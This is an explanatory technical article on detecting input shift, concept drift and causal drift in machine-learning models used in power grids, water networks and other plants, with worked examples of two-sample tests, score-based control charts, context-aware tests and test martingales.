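# Detecting contextual and causal drift in models deployed in physical systems

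## How a model in a working plant can fail while its inputs look normal

Operators of water networks, power grids, factories and data centres use machine-learning models to estimate quantities that no sensor measures, forecast demand and check sensor readings for signs of a fault. These models learned from past records, which describe the plant as it was then. Plants change when a crew fits a larger pump, a valve wears or a dispatcher opens a power line for maintenance. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) adds sensor degradation, material variability and new operating regimes to these causes. After such a change, a model can keep producing plausible but wrong numbers.

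X denotes a model's inputs and Y its target, the quantity it predicts. In the usual statistical vocabulary, *input shift* is a change in P(X), the distribution of the inputs, or how often each value or combination of values occurs. *Concept drift* is a change in P(Y|X), the way the target depends on the inputs. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, call these "virtual drift" and "real drift". A model can stay accurate under input shift if it learned the relation over a wide enough range, but concept drift makes the learned relation out of date. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution P(X, Y), which includes both kinds, but here it means only a change in P(Y|X).

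### Context and mechanism

Neither distribution describes a pump or a valve. That requires *context*, which *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) defines as any information beyond a model's inputs, predictions and labels (the true values of the target). In a plant, context includes the operating mode, maintenance records and switch positions. The paper gives the example of an online shop where a sudden drop in page visits from younger users sets off an alert. The same alert could result from a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers, which would be harmless, a competitor's flash sale, which would require retraining the model, or a silent change of data format, which would require repairing the pipeline. A sudden fall in a flow reading is just as ambiguous, since a public holiday, a new bypass pipe or a fouled sensor can cause it.

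Here, *contextual drift* means a change in the circumstances around a model that breaks an assumption made in training, whether or not the inputs look unusual. The term has no settled definition. For instance, *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) equates "context drift" with any change in the data distribution.

A *mechanism* is the rule by which some plant variables determine another, such as how a valve's opening sets the flow through it. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, write each variable as

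$$X_i := f_i(\mathrm{pa}_i, U_i),$$

where pa_i stands for the variable's direct causes, U_i for outside noise and f_i for the mechanism. *Causal drift* here means a change in one or more of the f_i, as opposed to a change in the values that go into them. This term is unsettled too. Barboza and colleagues believe theirs is the first work to define sources of drift causally, and *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (2025) uses "causal" for something else, namely the intervention on the variables that would reverse a drift.

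Causal drift and concept drift overlap but are not the same. Suppose a valve's opening sets a flow, and the flow sets the level in a tank. The valve wears, so the same opening now passes less water. A model that predicts the level from the valve's opening becomes inaccurate, but one that predicts it from the measured flow stays accurate, because flow still affects the level in the same way, even though the flow readings have changed. Barboza and colleagues prove more generally that when a mechanism upstream of the target changes, the target's distribution given all its direct causes stays the same.

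Concept drift, a change in the relation between a model's inputs and the quantity it predicts, can also occur without any change in how the equipment works. Suppose hot weather affects both the fan speed in a data centre and the power its chillers draw, and a model predicts the power from the fan speed alone. An unusually hot summer can change the relation between fan speed and power even though the chillers respond to heat exactly as before.

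### How a test of the inputs works

The most common monitor for a deployed model is a *two-sample test*, which checks statistically whether two batches of data come from the same distribution. Hinder and colleagues divide the procedure into four stages. An engineer first picks a reference window, often from the training data, and a window of recent readings. The software then summarises each window, computes a distance between the summaries, and converts that distance to a standard scale so that it can raise an alarm when the result exceeds a fixed threshold. Much of the method's appeal is that it needs no labels.

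For a single variable the standard choice is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test. For every value x it takes the fraction of readings below x in each window, and its distance is the largest gap between the two fractions:

$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{ref}}(x) - F_{\text{recent}}(x) \right|.$$

Suppose the power entering a grid at one point was spread evenly between 80 and 100 megawatts (MW) in the reference window and is now spread evenly between 95 and 115 MW. Three quarters of the old readings lie below 95 MW and none of the new ones do, so the gap D is 0.75. With 100 independent readings in each window, D would exceed about 0.19 only 5% of the time if both samples came from the same distribution, so the test raises an alarm.

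Running a separate KS test on each of a plant's variables misses any change that is only in how the variables move together. For example, two pumps that each run half the time might switch from running together to alternating. Each pump's record would look the same as before, so the KS tests would find nothing.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the variables jointly. It relies on a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two readings are. *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) defines MMD as the largest difference in average value that any function from a family fixed by the kernel can show between the two distributions. The form that software computes is easier to grasp. As *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) sets it out, one adds the average similarity within each batch and subtracts twice the average similarity between batches:

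$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = E[k(X,X')] + E[k(Y,Y')] - 2\,E[k(X,Y)].$$

In this formula only, X is a reading from the reference window, Y is a reading from the recent window, and a prime marks a second, independent reading from the same window. If both windows come from one distribution, the three averages are equal and the result is zero. The pump example codes "on" as 1 and "off" as 0 and uses a Gaussian kernel of width 1, so similarity falls smoothly with distance. The average similarity is then 0.68 within each window and 0.61 between them, so the squared MMD is about 0.15. To judge whether such a value is large, the software pools the readings, splits them randomly into two batches many times, and checks how often a random split gives a larger value.

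### A three-node grid

A small power network shows what these tests leave out. Three identical lines join nodes 1, 2 and 3 in a triangle. A generator supplies 90 MW at node 1, a town draws 90 MW at node 3, and node 2 neither supplies nor draws power. Power can flow from node 1 to node 3 directly or through node 2. The route through node 2 has two lines, so it has twice the reactance (the opposition a line offers to alternating current) and carries half as much power. The direct line therefore carries 60 MW and the other route 30 MW. Brown and Neumann (2025) solve the same triangle with 6 units of power in their lecture slides, *Power Flow*, and get 4 and 2.

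A model is trained to predict the flow on the direct line from the injections, the amounts of power entering or leaving at each node. Over many ordinary days, it learns that the flow is two thirds of the power entering at node 1. Then line 1-2 is disconnected. Power can no longer flow from node 1 to node 2, so all 90 MW takes the direct line. The generator and the town behave as before, so the injections are unchanged and the model still predicts 60 MW. If the line is rated for 75 MW, the prediction is within the limit while the actual flow is 15 MW over it.

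By contrast, a seasonal rise in load that lifts the typical injection from 90 to 105 MW shifts the inputs, but the two-thirds rule still holds, so a model that learned the rule remains correct. Input shift is not always harmless, because a more flexible model that was not trained on such loads might extrapolate badly. The *residual* in the table is the measured value minus the predicted value.

| Situation | Power in at node 1 | True flow, direct line | Prediction | Residual | Test on inputs |
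|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 90 MW | 60 MW | 60 MW | 0 | no alarm |
| Seasonal rise in load | 105 MW | 70 MW | 70 MW | 0 | alarm |
| Line 1-2 open | 90 MW | 90 MW | 60 MW | 30 MW | no alarm |
| Both at once | 105 MW | 105 MW | 70 MW | 35 MW | alarm |

In the last row, the alarm coincides with a real failure, but the load triggered the alarm. An engineer who attributed it to the season and closed the ticket would leave the fault in place.

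A *topology change* is a change in which parts of a physical system are connected, such as the opening of line 1-2. *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow* (2026) lists maintenance, faults and network expansion as causes. The connection map supplied to a model can also be wrong. In *Gradient-Free Topology Adaptation for Power Flow Surrogates via In-Context Whitening*, Jolotia and Pareek (2026) use the term "operator shift" for the effect, in which identical inputs lead to different outputs after the change. They report that models trained on one fixed network often become ten to a hundred times less accurate when a line goes out. *PFΔ* (2025), a benchmark for such models, also finds generally poor results with one or two lines missing.

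The outage is also causal drift. If node 2 had a small generator, a third of its output would reach node 3 through node 1 and the direct line. With line 1-2 open, none of it would take that route. The flow on the direct line has lost one of its causes, which Barboza and colleagues would class as structural drift.

Lowering the threshold does not help in the third row. The injections before and after the outage come from the same distribution, so an MMD test on all three of them has no more difference to detect than a KS test on one. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) state more generally, in *The Window Dilemma*, that detectors using only inputs can detect changes in P(X) but not in P(Y|X).

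A meter on the direct line would reveal the error immediately, since the first reading after the outage would leave a residual of 30 MW. Often there is no such meter, because many models exist to estimate something nobody measures. In other cases the true value arrives late or a person has to supply it. Chen and colleagues describe validation that has to wait until operation pauses. A residual also doesn't identify its cause, since a faulty flow meter that read 30 MW too high would produce the same residual with every line in service.

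Models that recognise faults can also fail when they meet an *unseen fault*, a type of fault absent from the data used to train the model or monitor. A classifier trained on leaks and stuck valves has no category for a cracked impeller. Unless its designers gave it a way to reject unfamiliar cases, it will classify the new fault as a leak, a stuck valve or normal running.

### False alarms and delay

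Two figures describe how well a monitor works. The *false-alarm rate* is how often it raises an alarm when nothing harmful has changed, and the *detection delay* is the time between a change and the alarm it triggers.

The word "harmful" matters in the first definition. A statistician calls an alarm false only if the distribution stayed the same, and so would count the seasonal alarm in the table as a correct detection. A control-room operator would call it false because the seasonal change is harmless. The operator's sense applies here, so a two-sample test can make no statistical errors and still have a poor false-alarm rate. In interviews and case studies with practitioners, Leest and colleagues found the complaint that two-sample tests alert too often without knowledge of what is normal for the system. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (2022) addresses the same problem by letting the user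 specify which changes of context are permissible.

Even with no seasons, reducing false alarms makes real changes harder to detect. With one reading an hour, a KS test run every hour on the latest 100 readings at the 5% level raises an alarm in about 36 of the 720 hours of a month in which nothing has happened. Moving to the 0.1% level brings that below one hour a month, but raises the gap needed for an alarm from about 0.19 to about 0.28.

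If the meter at node 1 slips out of calibration and reads 15 MW too high, the input shift does mislead the model. Just after the slip, the recent window still consists almost entirely of good readings, and the gap grows only as bad ones replace them. It passes the looser threshold after roughly 26 hours and the stricter one after roughly 37, so the stricter threshold gives fewer alarms per month but detects this fault about eleven hours later.

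*Quickest change detection* is the branch of statistics that studies the trade-off between false alarms and detection delay. It usually measures false alarms by the average run length, the expected number of observations before an alarm when nothing changes, which *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) defines formally. The false-alarm rate in this literature is the reciprocal of the average run length. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that, for a given method, raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay. *Minimum Delay Object Detection From Video* (2019) points out that with no limit on false alarms, the best rule is to declare a change at the first observation. A reported detection delay is therefore almost meaningless without the false-alarm rate.

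Shortening a monitor's window makes it react faster but makes its estimates less steady. Better information can improve both speed and steadiness, as it does in monitors that use context, connection maps or a few labels.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

A mathematical proof covers every plant that meets its assumptions, but an engineer can't use it to check whether a particular plant meets them. Simulation gives clean measurements because the experimenter chooses the change and when it happens. Khan and Sadaoui use artificial data streams for this reason, and add real ones because drift in real data can be noisy and hard to identify. However, a simulated network has only the disturbances its designers thought to include. Test rigs have real sensors and real wear, but someone still chooses the list of faults. A benchmark can withhold some of these faults from training to measure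 the response to unseen faults, but it can't test faults outside the list.

Records and trials from operating plants contain the actual mixture of harmless and harmful change. But as Gower-Winter and colleagues stress, people rarely know when real drift occurred, so missed changes are hard to count and alarms are hard to confirm. Better accuracy after an alarm and retraining doesn't prove that the monitor found anything, since frequent retraining on recent data often helps by itself. Surveys can document what operators do and what they find troublesome, and an incident report can establish that a failure happened at least once. Neither gives a failure rate, because plants that had no failures seldom write reports.

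## What theory says unlabelled inputs can and cannot reveal

Neither a KS test nor an MMD test on the injections could detect the outage in the three-node grid. A short proof shows that no other test using only the inputs could detect it either.

Take two plants, A and B, whose inputs follow exactly the same distribution, including their pattern over time. In plant A the target depends on the inputs as the model learned. In plant B that relation has changed. A monitor is any rule that turns a record x of inputs into an alarm or no alarm, perhaps with the help of some random numbers. Given the same record, the rule has the same chance of raising an alarm in both plants, because it never reads Y. Each record is also equally likely in both plants. Adding up over all possible records gives

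$$P_A(\text{alarm}) = \sum_x P(x)\,P(\text{alarm}\mid x) = P_B(\text{alarm}).$$

If plants A and B produce inputs with the same distribution, a monitor that sees only those inputs and raises a false alarm in 5% of windows in plant A will also raise an alarm in 5% of windows in plant B, where something is wrong. This is no better than raising alarms at random in 5% of windows. Longer records don't help, because the argument holds for records of any length.

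Watching the model's own output doesn't help either. *Request-and-Reverify* (Yu, Wang and Príncipe, 2018) describes detectors that use no labels and instead track a classifier's confidence, or the share of inputs near its decision boundary. But a fixed model computes its predictions and confidence from X, so these signals also have the same distribution in both plants.

### When the inputs and the relation change together

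Detectors without labels can still find concept drift if it comes with input shift. *Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024), a study with the telecommunications company Ericsson, points out that many methods advertised for concept drift monitor only the input distribution, P(X), and assume that it shifts at the same time as the concept.

Some plants satisfy this assumption, for example because the monitor reads something that the target affects. This could be a thermometer on the grid's direct line, since the line produces 2.25 times as much heat when it carries 90 MW instead of 60. The proof still holds, but X now includes the thermometer reading, whose distribution changes. Feedback can have the same effect. If a dispatcher cuts the generator to 75 MW, the injections shift and a KS test raises an alarm, but only after the dispatcher has noticed the overload.

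The assumption can also fail in practice. The ROUTER dataset in the Ericsson study covers a month of traffic at hundreds of network sites. Equipment upgrades twice changed how delay and packet stability related to congestion an hour later, but Pham and colleagues report no input shift in the data.

### When the inputs move and the model stays accurate

Inputs can also shift without changing the model's average error. Suppose Y = f(X) + noise, where the noise has mean zero and variance s² at every X, and the model has learned f exactly. Its mean squared error is then s² at every input, so the average stays s² however P(X) changes. A two-sample test with enough readings will still raise an alarm over the new inputs. The next section covers conditional tests and martingales, which are ways to discount shifts that an operator expects.

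Few models learn f exactly. Suppose the pressure lost in a pipe equals the square of the flow, in convenient units, and an engineer fits a straight line to it. The best line has slope 1 when the flow is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and slope 3 when it is spread evenly between 1 and 2. The pipe hasn't changed, but at a flow of 1.5 the first line predicts a loss of 1.33, while the true loss is 2.25.

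Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022), in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss*, examine whether a single model of a given type can come close to the best achievable loss (average error) in two periods at once. Input shift alone can rule this out for linear regression fitted by squared error, but never for decision trees or nearest-neighbour models. The result concerns what a model could learn from both periods together, so a tree trained only on loads up to 100 MW may still predict poorly above that.

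Learning theory bounds the loss in the new period by the loss in the old one plus the largest difference in loss that any model of the same type could show between the two. Hinder and colleagues note that for kernel-based binary classifiers this difference is an MMD. However, that MMD compares inputs and labels jointly, so a small MMD between input windows alone does not guarantee that the model is still accurate. The difference can also be large when the best decision boundary hasn't moved, because it is the worst case over all models of that type.

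### Does a model's loss track drift?

Once labels arrive, most methods that learn from data streams monitor the loss through the interleaved train-test error, which is computed by testing the current model on each new labelled point before training on it. In their 2022 paper, Hinder and colleagues argue that this error can change when the best model has not, and can stay the same when the best model has changed.

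In the first case, the meter that supplies the true values becomes noisier, so the loss rises even though no other model would do better. An example of the second case is a classifier that predicts a pump failure whenever vibration exceeds 5 mm/s, with vibration spread evenly between 0 and 10. At first, 90% of pumps above 5 fail and 10% of those below it do, so the classifier is wrong 10% of the time. With new bearings, every pump above 6 fails and none below 6 does. The classifier is now wrong only between 5 and 6, which is still 10% of the time. A chart of its error rate stays flat, although moving the threshold to 6 would remove every mistake.

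Hinder and colleagues conclude in their 2023 survey that loss is generally unsuitable for monitoring a system for drift, because its relationship to drift depends heavily on the type of model. A simulated leak experiment tests this argument (see "Simulated water and power networks").

However, an operator may not care about drift itself. Someone who relies on a flow estimate wants it to be accurate, and the loss measures that accuracy. This is largely consistent with the survey, which describes loss as a reasonable signal for deciding when to update a model. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what the monitoring is for, since a team looking for leaks needs to know about changes in the plant whether or not they affect a prediction.

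Today's loss can mislead even an operator who cares only about accuracy, because it averages over today's conditions. If a valve has worn only near its fully open position, the loss won't reflect the wear until demand forces the valve open, when errors may do the most harm.

### What labels buy

Labels make plants A and B distinguishable, because the pairs (X, Y) have different distributions even though the inputs do not. The number of labels needed depends on the size of the change relative to the noise. One reading was enough to reveal the outage in the grid. If the shift were a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, it would take about 900 labels for the average residual to be three standard errors from zero.

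The simplest detectors that use labels track the error rate. The drift detection method (DDM) tracks a classifier's accumulated error rate and signals when it has risen far enough above its lowest level. This rate rises slowly after a long period of few errors. For example, after 10,000 results at a 5% error rate, another 500 at 15% raise it only to about 5.5%. Adaptive windowing (ADWIN) avoids this by discarding the older part of its window whenever the average there differs too much from that in the newer part.

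Both depend on labels that arrive promptly. Suppose a laboratory checks three samples a day and takes two days to report. Collecting a hundred labels takes over a month, and they estimate a 5% error rate with a standard error of about two percentage points. The first evidence of a change also arrives at least two days late, whatever threshold is chosen.

One response is to request labels only when there is reason to suspect a change. Yu and colleagues continuously run a test that needs no labels, and request labels to confirm or reject each alarm. One version runs a KS test on each input and then, after an alarm, a two-dimensional KS test on each input paired with the label. This saves labels and removes some false alarms, but as the paper acknowledges, the first test limits what the system can detect. After the outage in the grid, the first test would raise alarms only at its false-alarm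 rate, so usually nobody would request the label that reveals the fault. The two-dimensional test can also confirm an alarm that it should reject, because it compares joint distributions, and a harmless shift in an input changes those too.

### A chart that responds to the relation

A better use of labels is to compute a quantity that averages zero as long as the relation between inputs and labels holds, however the inputs change. *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors* (Zhang, Bui and Apley, 2020) uses the *score*, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters. The score measures how far, and in which direction, each new observation would shift the fitted parameters.

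The simplest case is y = bx + noise, with normally distributed noise of variance s². The log-likelihood of one observation is

$$\log p(y\mid x;b) = -\frac{(y-bx)^2}{2s^2} + \text{constant},$$

and differentiating with respect to b gives the score

$$g = \frac{(y-bx)\,x}{s^2}.$$

While the relation holds, y − bx is pure noise, which averages zero at every x. The score therefore averages zero at every x, and so it averages zero over any distribution of inputs. Now let the slope change to b′. The residual y − bx becomes (b′ − b)x + noise, and the average score becomes

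$$E[g] = \frac{(b'-b)\,E[x^2]}{s^2}.$$

This is nonzero unless x is always zero. Input shift affects the signal's strength but cannot create a signal. In the grid, b goes from 2/3 to 1 when line 1-2 opens. With an injection of 90 MW and noise of 3 MW, the average score rises from 0 to 300, compared with an ordinary standard deviation of 30.

A plain residual would show that jump equally well, but the score is better when effects of opposite sign cancel in the average residual. Suppose the power transfer x between two districts is +50 MW by day and −50 MW by night, and the share carried by one line rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The residuals are then +5 MW by day and −5 MW by night, which average to zero, while the score averages 250/s² both day and night. Squared residuals would also reveal the change, but they rise whenever the noise grows, and the average score does not.

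With several parameters the score is a vector. Zhang and colleagues smooth it with an exponentially weighted moving average,

$$z_t = \lambda g_t + (1-\lambda)\,z_{t-1},$$

and raise an alarm when z_t lies too far from its usual value, measured relative to the normal scatter of the scores. The components that moved help an engineer see which parameters changed. The method needs a label for every observation it uses and a model with a differentiable likelihood, which includes regressions and neural networks but not random forests.

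The derivation also assumed that the straight line was the true relation. If it is only an approximation, the guarantee weakens. *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts* (Wu and Apley, 2026) proves that the average score of a misspecified model is still zero under the joint distribution of the training data, and becomes nonzero once the best-fitting parameters change. But those parameters can change because the inputs did. In the pipe example, the line fitted to flows between 0 and 1 has residuals that average zero in that range and 1.0 for flows between 1 and 2. If flows moved to the higher range, the chart would raise an alarm even though the pipe works exactly as before. The alarm is useful, since the model's predictions have become poor, but it isn't evidence that a mechanism changed. Conversely, a real change in the relation will not move the average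 score if it leaves the best-fitting parameters unchanged.

### Setting the alarm threshold

Zhang and colleagues set the threshold by fitting the model to one part of the training data and running the chart on the rest. Wu and Apley estimate that for a false-alarm rate of 0.001 per observation, the held-out part needs at least 10,000 labelled observations. They propose a bootstrap instead. It draws a training set of the original size with replacement, refits the model, and treats the roughly 37% of observations left out as future data. It then draws many artificial streams from the scores of those observations, runs the chart on each, and uses the results to set the threshold.

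The artificial streams vary too much because the left-out set is small. With 2,000 training observations and λ = 0.01, the paper's formula gives a long-run excess variance of about 25%. The method corrects for this excess, which would otherwise make the threshold too high and cause the chart to miss changes.

In a simulation with that sample size, the relation was y = 16x + 5 until observation 200, after which half the observations came from y = 12x + 3. In a typical run, the chart raised its alarm at observation 258. Over 50 repetitions without a change, its false-alarm rate stayed close to the intended 0.001, while the older method's exceeded 0.06. A second simulation used a neural network to predict the energy of two masses joined by springs, and changed the masses and one spring by 10% to 30%. Before the change, the chart's false-alarm rate was again close to or below 0.001, while the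 older method's was nearly a hundred times that when noise was low. Setting the threshold took 3.2 minutes without parallel computing.

These are good results, but each simulated observation was independent of the previous one. Hourly readings from a plant are usually similar to those just before and after them, which makes a moving average vary more, so a threshold set this way would probably give more false alarms than intended.

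### Getting by with few labels

CDSeer, a detector by Pham and colleagues, groups the latest 1,000 points into clusters to limit the labelling needed. An expert labels one point from each cluster. CDSeer then extends these labels to nearby points and uses the result to train a second model, the inspector. A Page-Hinkley test, an error-rate detector based on cumulative sums, tracks how often the inspector and the deployed model disagree. Because CDSeer requests labels without waiting for an input alarm, it can detect a change that does not affect P(X). However, it assumes that points in the same cluster share a label.

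The researchers compared CDSeer with a Page-Hinkley test given every label and with ECHO, an earlier detector that uses labels for inputs its classifier predicts with low confidence. Precision is the share of alarms that matched a real change, and recall is the share of real changes detected. Three of the datasets (ROUTER and the synthetic SEA and Sine) each have two known changes and no input shift.

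| Dataset | Detector | Precision | Recall | Points labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUTER | Page-Hinkley | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| ROUTER | ECHO | 14.3% | 100% | 48.1% |
| ROUTER | CDSeer | 71.4% | 100% | 0.6% |
| SEA | Page-Hinkley | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SEA | ECHO | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| SEA | CDSeer | 61.5% | 80% | 0.6% |
| Sine | Page-Hinkley | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Sine | ECHO | 100% | 50% | 0.03% |
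| Sine | CDSeer | 48.1% | 80% | 0.6% |

On the ROUTER dataset, CDSeer requested 80 labels in a month and ECHO requested 22,459. The paper's headline 57.1% improvement in precision is a difference in percentage points, between 71.4% for CDSeer and 14.3% for ECHO. That result comes from only two equipment upgrades at one company, and on the Sine dataset ECHO was more precise and used fewer labels. Three other datasets, on electricity prices, rainfall and computing jobs, have no known dates of change, so the researchers treated the Page-Hinkley test's alarms as the true changes. CDSeer's precision of 15% to 30% on those datasets therefore measures its agreement with another detector more than its success at finding real changes. The evaluation also left out detection delay.

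Sparse labels are a particular problem when the relation changes in only one region of the input space, as with the valve that has worn near its fully open position. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar, 2025) proposes PASS, which uses part of its label budget on points near those with large past residuals and the rest on regions it hasn't checked for a long time. A moving-average chart then tracks either the largest residuals or their variance.

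In simulations with two to eight input variables, the researchers shifted the target in 1% of the input space and allowed 20 labels per step. They set every chart to give one false alarm per 200 steps on average. PASS cut the average detection delay by 39% compared with choosing points at random. The score chart, though very effective against a change in slope, was often slower than a residual chart with random sampling, because a shift in 1% of the space barely changes the parameters of a model fitted to the whole space. Choosing points adaptively halved the score chart's delay.

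The absolute delays are less encouraging. With two inputs and an even split of the budget, PASS needed about 21 steps, or about 430 labels, to detect a shift of three noise standard deviations. For a shift of one standard deviation, it needed about 147 steps, not much less than the 200 steps between false alarms. The simulations also let the method request a label at any input value, whereas an operator can rarely run a pump at an arbitrary load just to check a model.

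A test on British electricity prices was closer to practice because the method could only choose which prices to look at. Pyeon and colleagues modelled 2020 prices from the hour of the day and the share of solar power, then monitored 2022, when the energy crisis had weakened the link between solar output and low prices. Using 8 of the 48 half-hourly prices each day, PASS raised alarms around 9 March and in mid-August, much as a chart using all 48 did. Random sampling of 8 prices a day detected only the August change.

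## Tests that allow for expected changes in operating conditions

Operators know in advance that many inputs will shift. Load rises in summer, a factory runs fewer lines at night, and a water utility draws on another reservoir in a dry spell. A two-sample test raises an alarm over each of these, and a threshold high enough to prevent that would also hide unexpected changes of the same size. A better approach is to remove the expected part of a change and test what is left. The researchers who developed such methods mostly tested them on synthetic data, photographs, medical records or robots, not in industrial plants.

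### Comparing readings taken under the same conditions

*Context-Aware Drift Detection*, by Oliver Cobb and Arnaud Van Looveren, presents a test for which the user chooses a quantity S to monitor and a context C that may change freely. For a pump, S could be the motor's power and C the load. The test checks whether P(S|C), the distribution of S in a given context, is the same in the reference and recent data, whereas an ordinary two-sample test compares P(S), the distribution of S across all contexts.

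For a single context c, the distance between the two periods is a conditional MMD, meaning the MMD between readings taken in that context:

$$U(c) = \mathrm{MMD}^2\big(P_{\text{ref}}(S\mid C=c),\; P_{\text{recent}}(S\mid C=c)\big).$$

With a continuous context such as outdoor temperature, no two hours match exactly, so the software gives most weight to readings whose contexts are close to c. It then averages U(c) over m contexts c₁ to c_m from the recent window:

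$$\hat{t} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} U(c_j).$$

This average focuses the test on the plant's current operating conditions. The software sets aside a quarter of the recent contexts to compute the average and uses the other readings to estimate U.

The software then tests whether the average is unusually large. It trains a classifier to estimate the *propensity score* e(c), the probability that a reading taken in context c comes from the recent window. It reassigns each reading to the recent batch with probability e(c), recomputes the average, and repeats this 100 times. An ordinary MMD test would instead shuffle all readings at random between the two batches, which would also shuffle the contexts and produce batches unlike the real ones. The p-value is the share of repeats that give a larger average than the real data did, and a low p-value triggers an alarm.

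Suppose a pump draws 20 kW at low load and 40 kW at high load. The reference data cover 100 hours at each load, and the recent data cover 100 hours at high load only. If we ignore scatter and use a Gaussian kernel of width 3 kW, two readings at the same load have similarity 1 and two at different loads have similarity close to 0. The average similarity is 0.5 within the reference data, 1 within the recent data and 0.5 between them, so the ordinary squared MMD is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. The conditional version compares the recent high-load hours only with the reference high-load hours and gives 0.

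| Recent data, all at high load | Ordinary squared MMD | Conditional squared MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Pump unchanged | 0.50, alarm | 0, no alarm |
| Worn bearing raises high-load power to 43 kW | 0.89, alarm | 0.79, alarm |
| Pump changed at low load only | 0.50, alarm | 0, no alarm |

The propensity score e is 0 at low load, because every low-load hour is in the reference data, and 0.5 at high load, because the high-load hours divide equally between the two periods. Each reassignment therefore leaves the low-load hours in the reference batch and assigns each high-load hour to either batch with equal probability. If the pump is unchanged and the readings have some realistic scatter, the actual division looks like any of the random ones. If a bearing is worn, the random divisions mix 40 kW and 43 kW readings in both batches, so the actual division differs clearly from them.

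In the last row, the test misses a real change because the pump hasn't run at low load since the change happened, so no test could find it in those data.

The choice of S also limits what the test can detect. In the three-node grid, taking the injections as S and the season as C would remove the seasonal alarm but still miss the outage of line 1-2. Taking the flow on the direct line as S and the injections as C would reveal the outage. This tests directly for concept drift, but it requires a meter on the line.

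In their simplest experiment, Cobb and Van Looveren drew S from a normal distribution centred on C, then halved the spread of C without changing how S depended on it. With 1,000 readings per batch, the ordinary MMD test gave p-values below 0.04 in at least 96 of 100 runs, so it would nearly always have raised an alarm at the 5% level. The conditional test's p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be when nothing relevant has changed.

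Small changes still take a lot of data to detect. In a harder version, the recent contexts formed two clusters, and S shifted by a quarter of its standard deviation in one of them. The score was how often a run with the change would get a lower p-value than a run without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The conditional test scored 0.56 with 128 readings, 0.80 with 1,024 and 0.91 with 2,048.

Allowing for context can also make a test more sensitive. One experiment used ImageNet photographs, with an image classifier's predictions as the context, and changed the content of one of six categories. With 1,024 images, the conditional test scored 0.95 and the ordinary MMD test 0.65, because the ordinary test also compares images from different categories, which adds noise.

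### Two assumptions that plants can break

The conditional test requires the user to record every context that matters. Suppose a crew opens a bypass valve each spring to flush a pipe, which raises the pump's power, and nobody logs the valve's position. With only the load as context, the test raises an alarm every spring. But adding variables to C can hide a fault if the fault affects them too. If C included the motor's current, a worn bearing would raise current and power together, power at a given current would look normal, and the test would miss the fault. C should therefore contain variables that operators set or that weather and demand determine (see "Experiments that separate new operating conditions from faults").

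The test also requires *overlap*, which means that every recent context must have a counterpart in the reference data. Reference contexts don't need recent counterparts, so it doesn't matter that the pump no longer runs at low load. But if operators run two pumps in parallel for the first time, e(c) is 1 in that mode, and no reassignment can move those hours into the reference batch. The software would have to extrapolate from other modes, so its p-value would be unreliable. The test might raise an alarm only because the mode is new, or it might miss a fault in the pumps.

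Another way to allow for expected change is to set a limit on input shift in advance, based on historical operating ranges, and then test whether the shift exceeds it. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) describes such a test and warns that choosing the direction of shift to test after seeing the new data generally invalidates its guarantee. Adding a variable to C after each unwanted alarm raises the same concern.

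### A running bet that nothing has changed

A test run every hour has many chances to raise a false alarm. *Test martingales* accumulate evidence in one running total and limit false alarms over the whole monitoring period.

The idea is easiest to follow as a bet. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. For each new reading, the software computes how strange it is, for example by the size of the model's residual. It then computes a p-value, the share of readings so far that are at least as strange. If nothing has changed and the order of the readings carries no information, a condition called *exchangeability*, this p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The gambler's wealth is multiplied by

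$$h(p) = 1 + \varepsilon\,(p - 0.5),$$

where the gambler chooses ε, between −1 and 1 here, before seeing p. The average of h over all values of p is exactly 1, so the bet is fair and the gambler can't expect to get richer. After a change that makes readings stranger, small p-values become common, and a gambler with ε = −1 profits. A p-value of 0.05 multiplies the wealth by 1.45, so thirteen in a row raise it from 1 to about 125.

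*Ville's inequality* limits how often luck alone can do this. If the bets are fair, the probability that the wealth M ever reaches a level c is at most 1/c:

$$P(\text{there is a time } t \text{ with } M_t \ge c) \le \frac{1}{c}.$$

A monitor that raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, however long it runs.

This strict guarantee makes detection slower, especially after a long quiet period. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, give two reasons. Readings taken after the change join the pool used for comparison, so later ones seem less unusual. Comparing only with a fixed reference set avoids this, but each bet then carries a small penalty because the set is finite, and the gambler has to win back losses from the quiet period. For one such monitor, the median delay grew roughly ninefold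 when the change came after 4,000 quiet readings. Liu and colleagues divide the initial wealth among many gamblers who start at different times, so that one starts just after the change with its share intact. On synthetic data and corrupted photographs, this method detected changes two to five times faster after 4,000 to 8,000 quiet readings.

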